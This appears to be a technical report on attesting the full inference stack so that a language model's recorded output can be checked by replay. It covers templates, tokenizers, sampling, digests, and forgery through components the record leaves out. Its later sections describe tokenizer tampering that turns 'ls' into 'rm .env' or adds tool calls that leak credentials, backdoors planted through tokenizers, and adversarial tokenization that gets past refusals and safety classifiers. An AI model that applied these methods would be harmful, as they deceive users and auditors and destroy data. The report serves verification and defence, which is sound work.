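# Attesting the full inference stack: what must be covered before a language model's output can be verified

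## How a language model turns a request into a recorded output

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Other software picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most people reach such models through a provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they see only the text that comes back. A provider or a customer can record the request, the output and a description of the components that produced it. If someone later doubts the output, another party can replay the request, meaning run it again on those components, and compare the results.

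A replay is informative only if the description covers everything that shaped the output. The inference stack is everything that turns a request into output text. Its largest part is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. It also includes the text that software wraps around the request, the table that converts text to numbers, the compiled program that does the arithmetic, the chip that program runs on, the rule for picking the next fragment of text, and the rule for stopping. Following one short request through the stack shows where each part enters.

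### One short request, step by step

Alibaba's Qwen team publishes Qwen3-8B as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files and see what each one does. Suppose a user types "Hello assistant" into a chat application that runs this model. The application sends a list of messages, each with content and a role ("user", "assistant", or "system" for standing instructions). Hugging Face hosts the model's files and maintains Transformers, a software library for running them. As its *Chat templates* explains, a chat model still only continues a single sequence of tokens (text fragments), so software must first join the messages into one sequence.

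The chat template flattens the messages in a request into a single string. It is a short program in the Jinja templating language, stored in a file named tokenizer_config.json, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*. Qwen's template writes each turn as an opening marker, the role, a line break, the content and a closing marker. It then adds the opening of an assistant turn, because without it a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates can also insert the current date, so the same file can produce different text on different days. The template in use may also differ from the one in the model's repository. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the manual for an open-source inference engine, lists a launch option (--chat-template) that lets an operator supply another template, and a request field that does the same.

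Next the tokenizer turns the text into numbers, using a vocabulary table (tokenizer.json in the model's repository). Qwen's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, a method that learns which fragments represent text in the fewest pieces. Qwen's *核心概念* ("core concepts") lists 151,643 fragments learned this way, with control tokens such as the turn markers numbered above them. According to a contributor's post on the model's Hugging Face page, "Hello assistant" with the template around it becomes 151644, 872, 198, 9707, 17847, 151645, 198, 151644, 77091, 198. Only two of the ten numbers represent the typed words, 9707 for "Hello" and 17847 for "assistant" with the space before it. In the header that opens the reply, "assistant" has no space before it and becomes 77091.

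The engine then runs a forward pass, feeding the ten numbers through the model's layers to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The weight files and config.json, which describes the model's architecture, define the mathematical calculation, and the number format determines how each step rounds. Qwen's *Transformers*, a guide to running the model with that library, says that setting torch_dtype="auto" selects a 16-bit format on modern devices and that leaving it out gives 32-bit arithmetic. Qwen also offers quantised versions, which use less memory because they store each weight in fewer bits. The engine build and the type of GPU (the graphics processor that does the arithmetic) also affect the rounding.

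Scores become a choice through the sampling rule. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1, a token that scores 2 points above another is about 7 times as likely; at T = 0.6 it is about 28 times as likely. Two further settings trim the list: top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A pseudorandom number generator then draws one of the survivors, and the same seed, or starting value, gives the same draws. (Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the highest score.) For Qwen3-8B the defaults sit in generation_config.json: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, and a top-k that Qwen gives as 20 in one guide and as 2 in the Transformers guide. Only the file itself can settle which is right, which is a small argument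 for recording files rather than descriptions of them. vLLM applies this file by default even when the request mentions no sampling settings at all, and a launch option turns that behaviour off.

Suppose the draw gives 9707, "Hello". The engine appends it, repeats the forward pass with eleven numbers, and gets 1196, " user". The next pass gives 151645, the marker that closes a turn. (The contributor typed this reply as an example. In its default mode, Qwen3-8B would produce a block of reasoning before any answer.) Generation stops at 151645 because generation_config.json lists it as an end token. The uploader of *Qwen3.5-9B (+ generation_config.json)*, a copy of a later model on Hugging Face, claims that the original lacks this file and that engines therefore generate past the end of the turn. This is one uploader's account, but the mechanism is plausible.

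Generation also ends when it reaches a cap on the number of new tokens, and this cap can greatly affect accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with the same weights, prompts and scoring, changing only the cap. With a cap of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, the model got 0.08% right. It got 51.55% right with 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024.

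Finally, the engine uses the tokenizer's table in reverse to turn the output numbers into text. vLLM drops control tokens at this step by default, so the user sees "Hello user", and a record of only the visible text omits the third number. vLLM can also return the token numbers on request, which allows a more exact comparison with a later replay.

### Who wants to check an output

The most obvious person to want verification is a customer who suspects the provider is serving a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a provider could bill for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but serve the 70-billion-parameter version or a quantised copy. Some swaps may not be intended to deceive, as when a provider reroutes requests under heavy load. In *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint proposing cryptographic proofs for model outputs, Song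 (2026) adds that a provider could save money without changing the weights by truncating the context, using a cheaper hidden system prompt, reducing the amount of reasoning, or returning a cached answer to a similar earlier request.

Customers have some reason to worry, at least about resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to pass requests on to official models such as GPT-5. It found evidence consistent with deceptive claims about which model was used at some endpoints. That evidence comes from fingerprints in the outputs, so it is not proof.

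Researchers who want to repeat a benchmark face a less adversarial version of the same problem. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues covering 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine. Yet when Pape and colleagues changed only the engine, one model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. If a paper doesn't name its engine, a second team that gets a different score can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or used different software.

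An auditor of a disputed decision needs to know whether a particular text came from the declared model under the declared instructions. Suppose a benefits office refused an application partly because of a model's output, and the applicant contests the refusal. The office holds the record of that output and has an interest in what the auditor finds. A government could face a similar question on a larger scale. If it required developers to declare what they run on their chips, it could test a declaration by replaying a sample of recorded outputs, but the developer would have ample means to prepare a false record.

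### Why the text alone is weak evidence

Cai and colleagues tested the available methods for judging a provider by its service's output, without the record. Most did badly against a provider trying to avoid detection.

One way to identify a model is to train a classifier to recognise its style. In earlier work, classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one series with around 80%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version of four open models to separate the originals from quantised copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Asking the models to identify themselves did no better. Their answers gave a family name and a developer but no reliable parameter count or level of quantisation, and they often claimed another identity when given a hidden instruction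 to do so.

A more careful method tests statistically whether outputs from the API and outputs from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same distribution. For larger models, this test had some ability to detect quantisation, but when the provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantised copy, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it detected little even when every output came from the quantised copy. It can also flag an honest provider because ordinary differences between inference engines shift the distribution too.

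Quantisation barely changes benchmark scores (78.17% against 77.84% for Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test). A provider who recognises benchmark questions can also send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B locally with greedy decoding, sent the same 100 prompts to several API services, and found that the local and API texts never matched exactly. The likely causes are GPU arithmetic that varies from run to run and differences in how providers implement inference. The test was in effect a replay with most of the stack unrecorded, so a mismatch could not show whether a provider was honest.

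Per-token probabilities give a stronger signal, but they also vary between engines and chips, and a provider can withhold them. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted hardware as the more robust option.

Their experiments date from early 2025, and text-based tests have improved since. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a newer test and tries it on quantisation as well as full replacement. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its test flagged a swapped base model in 78% of trials, but the same model at a neighbouring temperature in only 8%. The test is designed to catch model swaps and ignore honest retuning, so it leaves the sampling rule unchecked. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes methods that rely on output behaviour alone as often having limited robustness.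 These tests also need many outputs and yield a verdict on the service as a whole, so better statistics wouldn't help the auditor in the benefits case, who has one contested text and needs a record to check it.

### Digests, signatures and Merkle trees

A useful record has to identify large files without containing them, which it can do by storing a cryptographic digest of each file. A public function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit (32-byte) digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. So 32 bytes are enough to identify the roughly 16 gigabytes of Qwen3-8B's weights, but they don't show whether the provider actually loaded those weights.

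A digital signature ties a message to its signer. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for the message and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the signature fits that message and no other. This check shows that the key's holder signed that exact message, but not that the message is true. In this report, an attestation is a signed statement about which components were in use.

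A Merkle tree lets someone commit to many pieces of data by publishing a single digest. They compute a digest of each piece, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. After publishing the root, they can reveal any one piece along with the neighbouring digests on the path to the root. For about a million pieces (2²⁰), that path holds 20 digests, or 640 bytes, so a checker can test one block of a huge file without seeing the rest. Song uses such a tree to commit to the intermediate values of a model's computation, and the proof system then checks a random sample of them.

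### Replay and the parties to it

In a replay, the verifier (the party checking the claim) obtains the recorded components, computes their digests and compares them with those in the record. The verifier then runs the recorded request through these components and compares the new output with the recorded one. Some schemes require the two outputs to match bit for bit, while others accept small numerical differences as rounding.

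The prover is the party making a claim about the output, usually the provider. Song assumes a worst case in which the provider holds all the weights and keys, chooses the configuration, and can retry without limit until a false claim passes. The verifier may be the customer, an auditor, or anyone else with the necessary data.

The component publisher is a third party, alongside the prover and the verifier. Qwen publishes the weights, tokenizer and template of Qwen3-8B, and the vLLM project publishes the engine. If the verifier takes the expected digests (the reference values) from these publishers, the prover cannot hide an altered template in the record by supplying a matching digest. Open-weight models provide this separation with almost no extra work. A company that serves its own closed model is both prover and publisher, and outsiders usually lack the weights needed to run a replay.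 Without help, they can at most check the company's records against digests it published before the dispute arose.

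## What makes a record verifiable, and how an uncovered component allows forgery

A replay tests an output only if the record leaves the verifier no choice about what to run. To make this precise, treat the whole inference stack as one function and write the output as

y = f(c₁, …, cₙ, x),

where x is the request and c₁ to cₙ are the components, from the weights to the length limit. The record holds digests of some components; call that set A. The verifier can confirm that the components in A are the recorded ones. The remaining values have to come from somewhere else, usually from the party under scrutiny. A replay can therefore end in a match for any output in the acceptance set

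S(A, x) = { f(c₁′, …, cₙ′, x) : cᵢ′ = cᵢ for every i in A }.

A record is consistent with every output the stack could give for the request if the covered components stay as recorded and the others take any value. These outputs always include the true one. The record is complete for that request if there are no others.

Adding a digest never enlarges the set, but some components don't need one because they cannot change the output. For example, the seed has no effect on greedy decoding, and whether the length limit was 512 or 1,024 tokens makes no difference if the answer ended after 40. The same list of digests can therefore be complete for one request and incomplete for another, so a scheme meant for all requests has to cover every component that can affect the output of any of them.

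Uncovered components also differ in how much they let a prover change the output. If the length limit is uncovered, the prover can cut an answer short but not reword it. If the template is uncovered, the prover can produce almost any text by writing a template that tells the model what to answer.

### The one-word limit

Suppose a public office uses a language model to clear payments, and for one payment the model's full answer is "Approved only if the director signs". The office stores the request, the output, and digests of the weights, tokenizer, template and engine build, but it does not record the limit on output length. Decoding is greedy, so no token is chosen at random. For simplicity, assume each word is one token.

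An official has made the payment without the director's signature. Before the audit, the official shortens the stored output to "Approved" and tells the auditor that the limit was one token. The auditor obtains the components, confirms every digest, sets the limit to one and replays the request. The scores for the first token do not depend on how many tokens will follow, so the engine picks "Approved" again and stops, exactly matching the stored output.

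With the limit uncovered, the acceptance set has six members: "Approved", "Approved only", and so on up to the whole sentence. A digest of the limit, fixed at the time of the run, would reduce the set to one. Protecting the weights better would not help, since the limit is not part of the model; Verma classes it as a setting of the surrounding software. Storing token numbers helps a little, because the shortened answer lacks the end marker that a finished answer has. The auditor can then see that something cut the output off, but not whether it was the engine during the original run or the official afterwards.

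Cryptographic proofs can have the same gap. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced particular tokens. The statement to be proved includes a stopping rule, with the stop tokens and a maximum length. An output satisfies the rule only if no token before the last is a stop token, and the last token either is a stop token or falls exactly at the maximum length. Without this rule, any opening stretch of a valid output would also be valid, so a server could truncate its answers and still pass verification. According to Solberg, Anthropic's proof system FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a shorter reply. Even with the rule, the verifier must know which maximum length applied, because a prover free to choose it could set it to the point where it cut the answer off.

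An empty answer is the extreme case. Song allows it in only three circumstances: the length budget was zero, a public code shows that a separate filter blocked the request before the model ran, or the client cancelled before the first token.

### Forgery and repudiation

The official committed a forgery, which means getting a verifier to accept an output that the claimed stack would not give for the claimed request. The word has a related meaning for message authentication codes, which are tags that only the holder of a secret key can compute. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that forgery there means producing a new message and tag that pass verification without the key. A replay may involve no key, and the forger needs only a choice that the record leaves open.

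Repudiation is the opposite of forgery, in that someone disowns a true output by presenting a different value for an uncovered component. Suppose the office really had set the limit to one, because its payment software could read only a single word, and made the payment after the model output "Approved". When someone questions the payment, the office claims that the limit was 200. The replay then produces the whole sentence, which doesn't match the stored output, and the office blames whoever kept the log.

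Both tricks work only if the acceptance set has more than one member. The gap also hurts honest parties, because an office that did use a limit of one cannot prove it.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* describes a hypothetical lawsuit in which a user complains of a harmful output and the provider denies having generated it. The paper proposes a test based on the fact that a model's token probabilities, suitably transformed, lie on an ellipse particular to that model. If the law required providers to share the ellipse with a trusted third party, that party could check whether the disputed probabilities came from the provider's model. This could settle which model was responsible, but it would not settle the payment dispute, because both sides there agree on the model and the probabilities behind a shortened answer lie on the same ellipse as those behind the full one.

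### Who changes the component, and when

The official in the example is a prover who picks the component after seeing the true output. A digest prevents this only if someone fixed it before there was a reason to cheat. Verma recommends creating the record before the model launches instead of reconstructing it later. That guards against honest mistakes, but an office can still rewrite a record that never leaves its own disk. Depositing a digest of the record with an outside party at the time of the output prevents this, provided the office can deposit only one. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a scheme for proving randomly selected parts of a model's computation. It requires an outside service to accept exactly one commitment for each request, because a prover who registers many can still choose among them later.

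A provider can also swap the component while serving. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assumes a provider that controls the whole serving stack and may switch between the declared model and cheaper ones. The record is then false from the start, even if it is deposited early. A replay can still expose the swap, because running the declared weights, whose digest is in the record, will often give different text, though rounding can also change the text. *DiFR* (2025) relies on this to treat the output tokens as evidence of how the provider computed them, which works if the specification is tight enough and requires no extra mechanism from honest providers.

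Replay can't expose a swapped component that the record doesn't cover, because the provider can hand over the version it actually used and claim it was the agreed one. Binding the provider to its own intermediate calculations doesn't help either, because, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out, a prover can commit consistently to a transcript that came from a different model.

The hardest case is a distributor who alters a file before an honest operator hashes it. Suppose the distributor replaces the publisher's chat template c with a template c′ that contains a hidden instruction, then uploads this copy of the model. The operator downloads c′, computes its digest, serves requests and records everything faithfully. The auditor obtains c′ from the operator, finds that the digest matches, replays the request and gets the recorded output. The record is complete by the definition above, since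 fixing c′ leaves only one possible output, but that output isn't the one the publisher's model would have given.

No test limited to the record and the operator's files can detect this. An honest operator would hold identical files if c′ really were the publisher's template, so a test that rejected the files in one situation would reject them in the other. The auditor needs a reference value from a source that the distributor does not control. A digest posted beside the download does not help if the distributor runs that page, because the distributor can post the digest of c′.

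*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in the memory component of language models, includes a defence based on reference values. The producer signs a list of digests of every file in an approved release. Before the model is loaded, a program confirms the signature, recomputes the digests and rejects any file that is missing, added or modified. In a test on a full production model, the program passed the original and rejected the attacked version, flagging exactly the six arrays of weights that the attack had changed. The list has to cover all the files because this attack does not change the memory table, so a digest of the table alone would still match. The program cannot detect files that were already malicious when the producer signed them, a compromised build or signing system, or changes made after the check.

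A reference value is only as trustworthy as its source. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed statements about API responses, acknowledges that if the issuer is malicious, or the verifier trusts the wrong issuer, the signature proves only that this issuer signed. Solberg rules out the server as a source of reference digests. Lim and Yong note that a digest identifies particular weights, not a marketing name. If the party running the model also registers the digests, someone else still has to confirm that those weights are the advertised model.

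### What an exact replay needs

Verma distinguishes three meanings of "reproducible": stable statistics over many runs, stable results on a task, and identical tokens. An auditor needs identical tokens to check a single disputed output by exact replay. For this, Verma gives a list of fields, in four groups, called the exact-replay manifest.

| Group | Fields in Verma's manifest |
|---|---|
| Text handling | Tokenizer revision; exact bytes of the chat template; raw bytes of the prompt; dataset item numbers |
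| Numbers | Model revision or hash; number formats of the weights and of cached intermediate values; quantisation method and calibration files; versions of the engine, framework, GPU software, driver and kernel libraries; GPU model, count and how they share the model; attention implementation; deterministic-operation settings |
| Run-time state | Decoding settings, including the length limit; stop conditions; random-number state; cache setting, contents and history; request order; batching policy and limits; other requests in the same batch |
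| Scoring | The program that extracts or checks the answer, if the result to reproduce is a score |

Scoring is on the list because the output in a benchmark dispute is a number, and producing that number includes extracting answers from the model's text. Verma generated one set of answers to 1,319 mathematics problems and scored the same text with three extraction rules. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule.

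Run-time state is the hardest group to record because much of it is events on the server, not files. Many engines keep a prefix cache, which stores the work done on the opening of one request so that later requests with the same opening can reuse it. In Verma's tests on three models, switching the cache on or off changed the generated text for 34% to 47% of prompts on average, though overall accuracy hardly changed. An exact replay may therefore depend on what other customers asked earlier. For such cases, Verma proposes keeping a "replay bundle", which adds the sequence of requests, batches and cache states, the random-number states, and an image of the software environment to the ordinary record.

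Even then, Verma describes the fields as necessary controls, not a guarantee, and claims only that a manifest makes known differences visible and helps to diagnose a failed replay. A replay can still fail if the two environments are not equivalent or an operation is nondeterministic, which gives the output a cause not listed among the inputs of f. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found such an operation in the LMDeploy engine. When two tokens tie for the highest score, the PyTorch library always takes the lower-numbered token, while LMDeploy picks arbitrarily because its parallel code has a race between GPU operations. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule changed one model's accuracy on a 198-question science test by 3.54 percentage points, a net change of seven questions.

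Other schemes list different components. Song's scheme commits to fourteen items, including text the provider injects into the prompt and the program that turns a required output format into a set of allowed tokens. Lim and Yong acknowledge that the digests in their code cover only the linear weights and the scaling data for intermediate values. They say a registry must also fix the normalisation parameters, the interpretation of the model graph, the tokenizer revision, the decoding policy and the software version.

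A list of the components that need digests cannot by itself show that it is complete. A researcher can test a component by changing it, holding the others fixed and comparing the outputs. If the output changes, the component needs a digest. If it stays the same on a few hundred prompts, a later prompt may still reveal a difference.

### Digests that cover less than they seem to

A digest identifies a string of bytes, and two different records can produce the same string. Suppose the payment office's software joins the length limit and the seed as text before hashing them. A limit of 1 with a seed of 28 gives "128", and so does a limit of 12 with a seed of 8. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so only the limit affects the output. The model outputs "Approved" with a limit of 1 and the full sentence with a limit of 12. Both records match the digest, so the office can present whichever it prefers.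 The hash function works correctly in this case, since it receives the same input both times.

The usual remedy is to write the length of each field before its content. The two records become "1:1, 2:28" and "2:12, 1:8", which have different digests. Solberg does this for every message that the prover sends. Song requires it for requests and also distinguishes a missing field from a null value, an empty string and an empty list. Engines replace a missing field with its default, so when a request to Qwen3-8B in vLLM omits the temperature, the engine normally uses 0.6. If the record stored the missing temperature as 0, the replay would use greedy decoding instead.

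A correct digest can also belong to a file that the engine never used. An operator could hash the published tokenizer_config.json and then start vLLM with the option that supplies a different chat template. The digest would match the publisher's, but the model would receive different text. The option that makes vLLM ignore generation_config.json creates the same problem for the sampling defaults.

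Sometimes the inference engine changes the input without being asked. Pape and colleagues applied the chat template themselves and told the Ollama engine to pass their text through raw, but Ollama still inserted a start-of-text token at the front. Digests of the template and the prompt would both have been correct without revealing the added token. The record should therefore contain the values in force after every override, including the token numbers that actually entered the model. Solberg's statement is about token numbers for a related reason. The client runs the tokenizer itself and must receive the full sequence, including any system prompt the server added, so a proof fails if the start of its sequence is hidden from the client.

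Labels whose meaning can change are a simpler version of the problem. A revision called "main" refers to whatever the publisher uploaded last, and Verma recommends that automated checks reject any record that uses it. Verma's sample record, whose values are illustrative, lists the format of cached values as "auto", which leaves the choice to the engine. Its digest for the chat template begins with e3b0c44298fc, as does the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. In a real record, this would suggest that the software had hashed empty input, and an auditor without a reference value could easily miss it.

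### Assuming the public defaults

Most of these settings rarely vary, so a verifier could assume the public default for anything the record leaves out. This is effective against forgery because the acceptance set then has only one member, and the official cannot choose a convenient limit.

But it works only if the auditor refuses to consider any other value, and that refusal makes outputs easier to repudiate. An honest operator who used an unusual setting and forgot to record it will fail the check. An operator who wants to disown an output can therefore omit the setting on purpose and cite the failed replay as evidence that the output is not theirs.

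Assuming a default also works only if engines share it, but Pape and colleagues traced the largest score differences between engines to their different defaults. Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Turning it off raised accuracy on school mathematics by 11.67 percentage points for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and 1.67 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing Ollama's extra start token raised accuracy by 7.35 and 8.34 points respectively.

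Before these corrections, the DeepSeek model gave different final answers under Ollama and the Transformers library on 27.37% of the problems. An auditor who checked Ollama records using the library's defaults would therefore have found different answers, not just different wording, on those problems, even though nobody had cheated.

The objection holds when the record names the engine and its exact version, that version has a documented default, and the operator declared beforehand that any unrecorded setting was at its default. Naming the version then covers the default too. It also holds when the component makes no difference. For example, the start-token problem did not affect Qwen3 4B because its template does not use that token.

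Run-time state, such as which requests shared a batch or what the cache held at the time, has no public default that an auditor can look up. After Pape and colleagues aligned the prompts and decoding settings, prefix caching could still shift scores, in some cases by several percentage points. The operator has to record this state or run an engine whose output does not depend on it.

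## Tokenizers: the tables between text and token numbers

An auditor who knows every engine setting still can't check an answer without the tokenizer, which stands between the text and the model at both ends. Write E for encoding (text to token numbers), D for decoding (numbers back to text) and g for everything in between. Then

t = g(E(x)) and y = D(t),

where x is the prompt text, t is the list of output token numbers and y is the text the user sees. Digests of the weights, engine and sampling rule fix g, but they leave the prover free to choose E and D.

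### What a tokenizer contains

Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) divides a tokenizer's work into five stages. Normalisation standardises the text, for example by lowercasing it, though some tokenizers, such as Llama's, skip this. Splitting rules then cut the text into chunks, so that "hello world" becomes "hello" and " world". The tokenization algorithm breaks each chunk into tokens and looks up their numbers in the vocabulary. A post-processor may add tokens that mark the start and end of the sequence. Finally, a decoder turns numbers back into text.

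Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and joins neighbours by applying a list of merge rules in the order in which training produced them. As a toy example, take the word "notable" and seven rules: n+o, a+b, l+e, no+t, t+ab, ab+le, tab+le. The first three turn the seven letters into "no", "t", "ab", "le". The fourth joins "no" and "t", which leaves no "t" for the fifth to use. The sixth joins "ab" and "le", giving "not" followed by "able".

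Special tokens, such as the markers that open and close a turn, bypass the merges. The software keeps their strings in a separate table and searches the text for them first.

For most models on Hugging Face, the vocabulary and merges are in tokenizer.json, separate from the weights, so a digest of the weight files doesn't cover them. The GGUF format stores the vocabulary in the same file as the weights, so a digest of the whole file covers both.

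### Swapping two entries in the output table

Imagine that the benefits office from the first section asks a model to answer each application with one word, "approve" or "deny". An official wants to approve an ineligible applicant and blame the model. The official swaps two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary:

| Token number | Score from the model | Published table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|---|
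| 5120 | 14.2 | deny | approve |
| 7304 | 11.7 | approve | deny |

The model gives token 5120 the higher score, so greedy decoding picks it, and the altered table turns it into "approve". An auditor who replays the request on the recorded weights and engine gets the same scores, 14.2 and 11.7, and the same token, all matching bit for bit. If the auditor then decodes the token with the office's copy of the tokenizer, the text matches too.

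The swap can leave the prompt's tokens unchanged, even though the instruction contains both words. Each word in "approve or deny" follows a space, and vocabularies usually have separate entries for a word with a space before it. The reply starts without a space, so it uses the entries that the official swapped.

*Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses), calls it a decoding attack when the model outputs the token numbers for the right answer but the tokenizer turns them into text that gives a different one.

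An attacker can also make a token decode to text that was not in the vocabulary. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-4 model without changing the weights. Token 3973 normally decodes to "ls", a command that lists files. After the edit it decoded to "rm .env", which deletes a file that often holds passwords. When a user asked the model to run "ls", it predicted token 3973 as before, and the shell received the deletion command. Another edit changed token 60, the closing bracket that ends a list of tool calls, so that it decoded to an additional tool call followed by the bracket. Every tool call the model made was then followed by a second one, which in one version sent the machine's stored credentials to the attacker.

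These are demonstrations without measured success rates, but measuring them would add little because the decoder looks up the same entry every time. An entry can also hold a string of any length. If the attestation doesn't cover the output table, a one-token answer can therefore decode to any text, and the acceptance set has no useful limit.

### Changing what the model reads

The simplest edit on the input side gives a word another word's number. NVIDIA demonstrated this with the tokenizer of BERT, an older model that classifies text rather than chatting. The sentence "deny all unauthorized users" normally becomes 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102, where the first and last numbers mark the ends of the sequence. The team changed the entry for "deny" from 9772 to 3499, the number for "allow", so the model would receive an instruction to allow all unauthorized users. NVIDIA showed the altered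 sequence but did not show a model acting on it.

The attacker needs write access to the model's repository or to the local folder where the software caches its files. NVIDIA suggests that a script could make the edit during a container image build or each time a notebook starts. A program can also be pointed to a different cache folder, so NVIDIA recommends checking the tokenizer at run time as well as on disk. It also warns that investigators may struggle to explain odd behaviour if the logs contain only text. In a replay, a log that recorded "deny all unauthorized users" but no tokenizer digest would be consistent with whichever tokenizer the prover supplied.

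An altered merge rule is harder to notice because encoding text and then decoding it still returns the original. If someone swaps the fourth and fifth rules in the toy example, t+ab comes before no+t. The algorithm joins "t" and "ab" first, then "tab" and "le", so "notable" becomes "no" and "table", which still decode to "notable". The attacker has less control than with a changed token number, since it is hard to predict how a model will respond to an unusual split.

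*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) showed that such edits work. In its scenario, an attacker downloads a public model, alters only the tokenizer and publishes the result. One version of the attack swaps the dictionary positions of a trigger word and a replacement. To reverse a set of positive words, it averages their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), finds an antonym, collects that antonym's nearest neighbours, and pairs them with the trigger words so that the total distance is as large as possible. The other version inserts extra tokens beside the trigger, so that the model can receive "very good obama" where the text has only "Obama".

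Huang and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks, using three models per task. In sentiment classification, substitution produced the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 87% of cases, and insertion in 70% to 97%. In recognising names, substitution always worked and insertion worked in 80% to 92% of cases. In translation, both always worked, and translations of sentences without a trigger scored exactly the same as before. The models are small by current standards, and the success rates on one sentiment dataset are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had only about 32 sentences. Still, the translation result shows why spot checks with ordinary prompts can miss an altered tokenizer that comparing digests would reveal.

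Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* describes how someone can deliberately raise the bill of anyone who pays per token by editing the tokenizer to split text into more tokens than necessary. It adds that this can also happen by accident, for instance through a poorly tested update.

### One text, many token sequences

Even with the correct vocabulary, the same text can be encoded as different sequences of token numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary and spell the same word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls the tokenizer's own choice the canonical tokenization. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

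The model receives different inputs in each case, and its training mostly used the canonical one. Mistral AI gives the example of a web address, where "://" is usually a single token. If a prompt ends with ":" as a separate token, the model may produce an invalid address instead of continuing with "//", because "//" rarely or never followed that token in training.

Geh and colleagues measured the effect on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions and sampled 128 tokenizations of each question at every distance from the canonical one, where distance is the number of tokens that have to be inserted. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, so the models could still interpret tokenizations close to the canonical one.

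The models' refusals were less robust. Geh and colleagues wrote a search that starts from one tokenization of a harmful request, tries small changes to the split without changing the text, and keeps whichever makes a compliant reply most probable. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how fully it answered the request. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2. A separate safety classifier, LlamaGuard, let through 3.3% of these requests in canonical form and 16.2% after the search.

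The search requires access to the model's probabilities and a way to submit token numbers directly. Commercial services rarely let outsiders submit token numbers, but a prover who runs the engine has both kinds of access and can look for a way to split the recorded text into tokens that leads to the answer they want.

Models also produce unusual splits themselves. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while encoding the same text later gives "HAV" and "ING". vLLM raises this as a problem for training, but it also affects verification. A verifier who has only the text of an answer and tries to compute the probability of each token may score tokens that the model never chose.

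Tool calls make the problem worse because the server parses the model's text into a structured object, and software later turns that object back into text, possibly with different spacing. According to vLLM, some parsers also correct errors in the call's format. A record of the object could then show a valid tool call when the model wrote a malformed one.

### When the tokenizer changes honestly

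A bug fix in the tokenizer can also make a text-only record fail. A user's report on GitHub compares how two consecutive releases of Hugging Face's tokenizers library encode " Arthropoda" with the Llama 3 8B tokenizer. Version 0.19.0 encodes it as three tokens (1676, 98643 and 14320), while version 0.19.1 encodes it as one (112328). The user had evidence that the newer behaviour matched the model's training, and suggested that the release announcement should have advised people more prominently to re-encode their training data.

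An auditor who used the newer release to check an output from the older one would send the model a different prompt. The digest of the tokenizer file wouldn't reveal this if only the code that reads the file had changed. The record therefore has to specify the library version as well as the file.

In another case the file itself was wrong. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reports that tokenizer.json for Mistral Small 3.1 contained a different splitting pattern from the one in the company's library. The faulty pattern had a case-insensitive rule for English contractions such as "don't". When the word "The" appeared in single quotation marks, the rule matched the opening mark and the T as the end of a contraction and split the word in two. The correct tokenizer encodes "The" as 1784, while the faulty file gives 1084 for "T" and 1268 for "he".

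Mistral AI found a difference in fewer than 1% of tokens, but a low rate per token can still affect many prompts. If one token in a thousand differed, independently of the others, about 63% of 1,000-token prompts would contain at least one difference. Users can now apply the correction by setting an option when they load the tokenizer. The same file can therefore produce two token sequences for the same text, depending on that option, which a list of file digests would not include.

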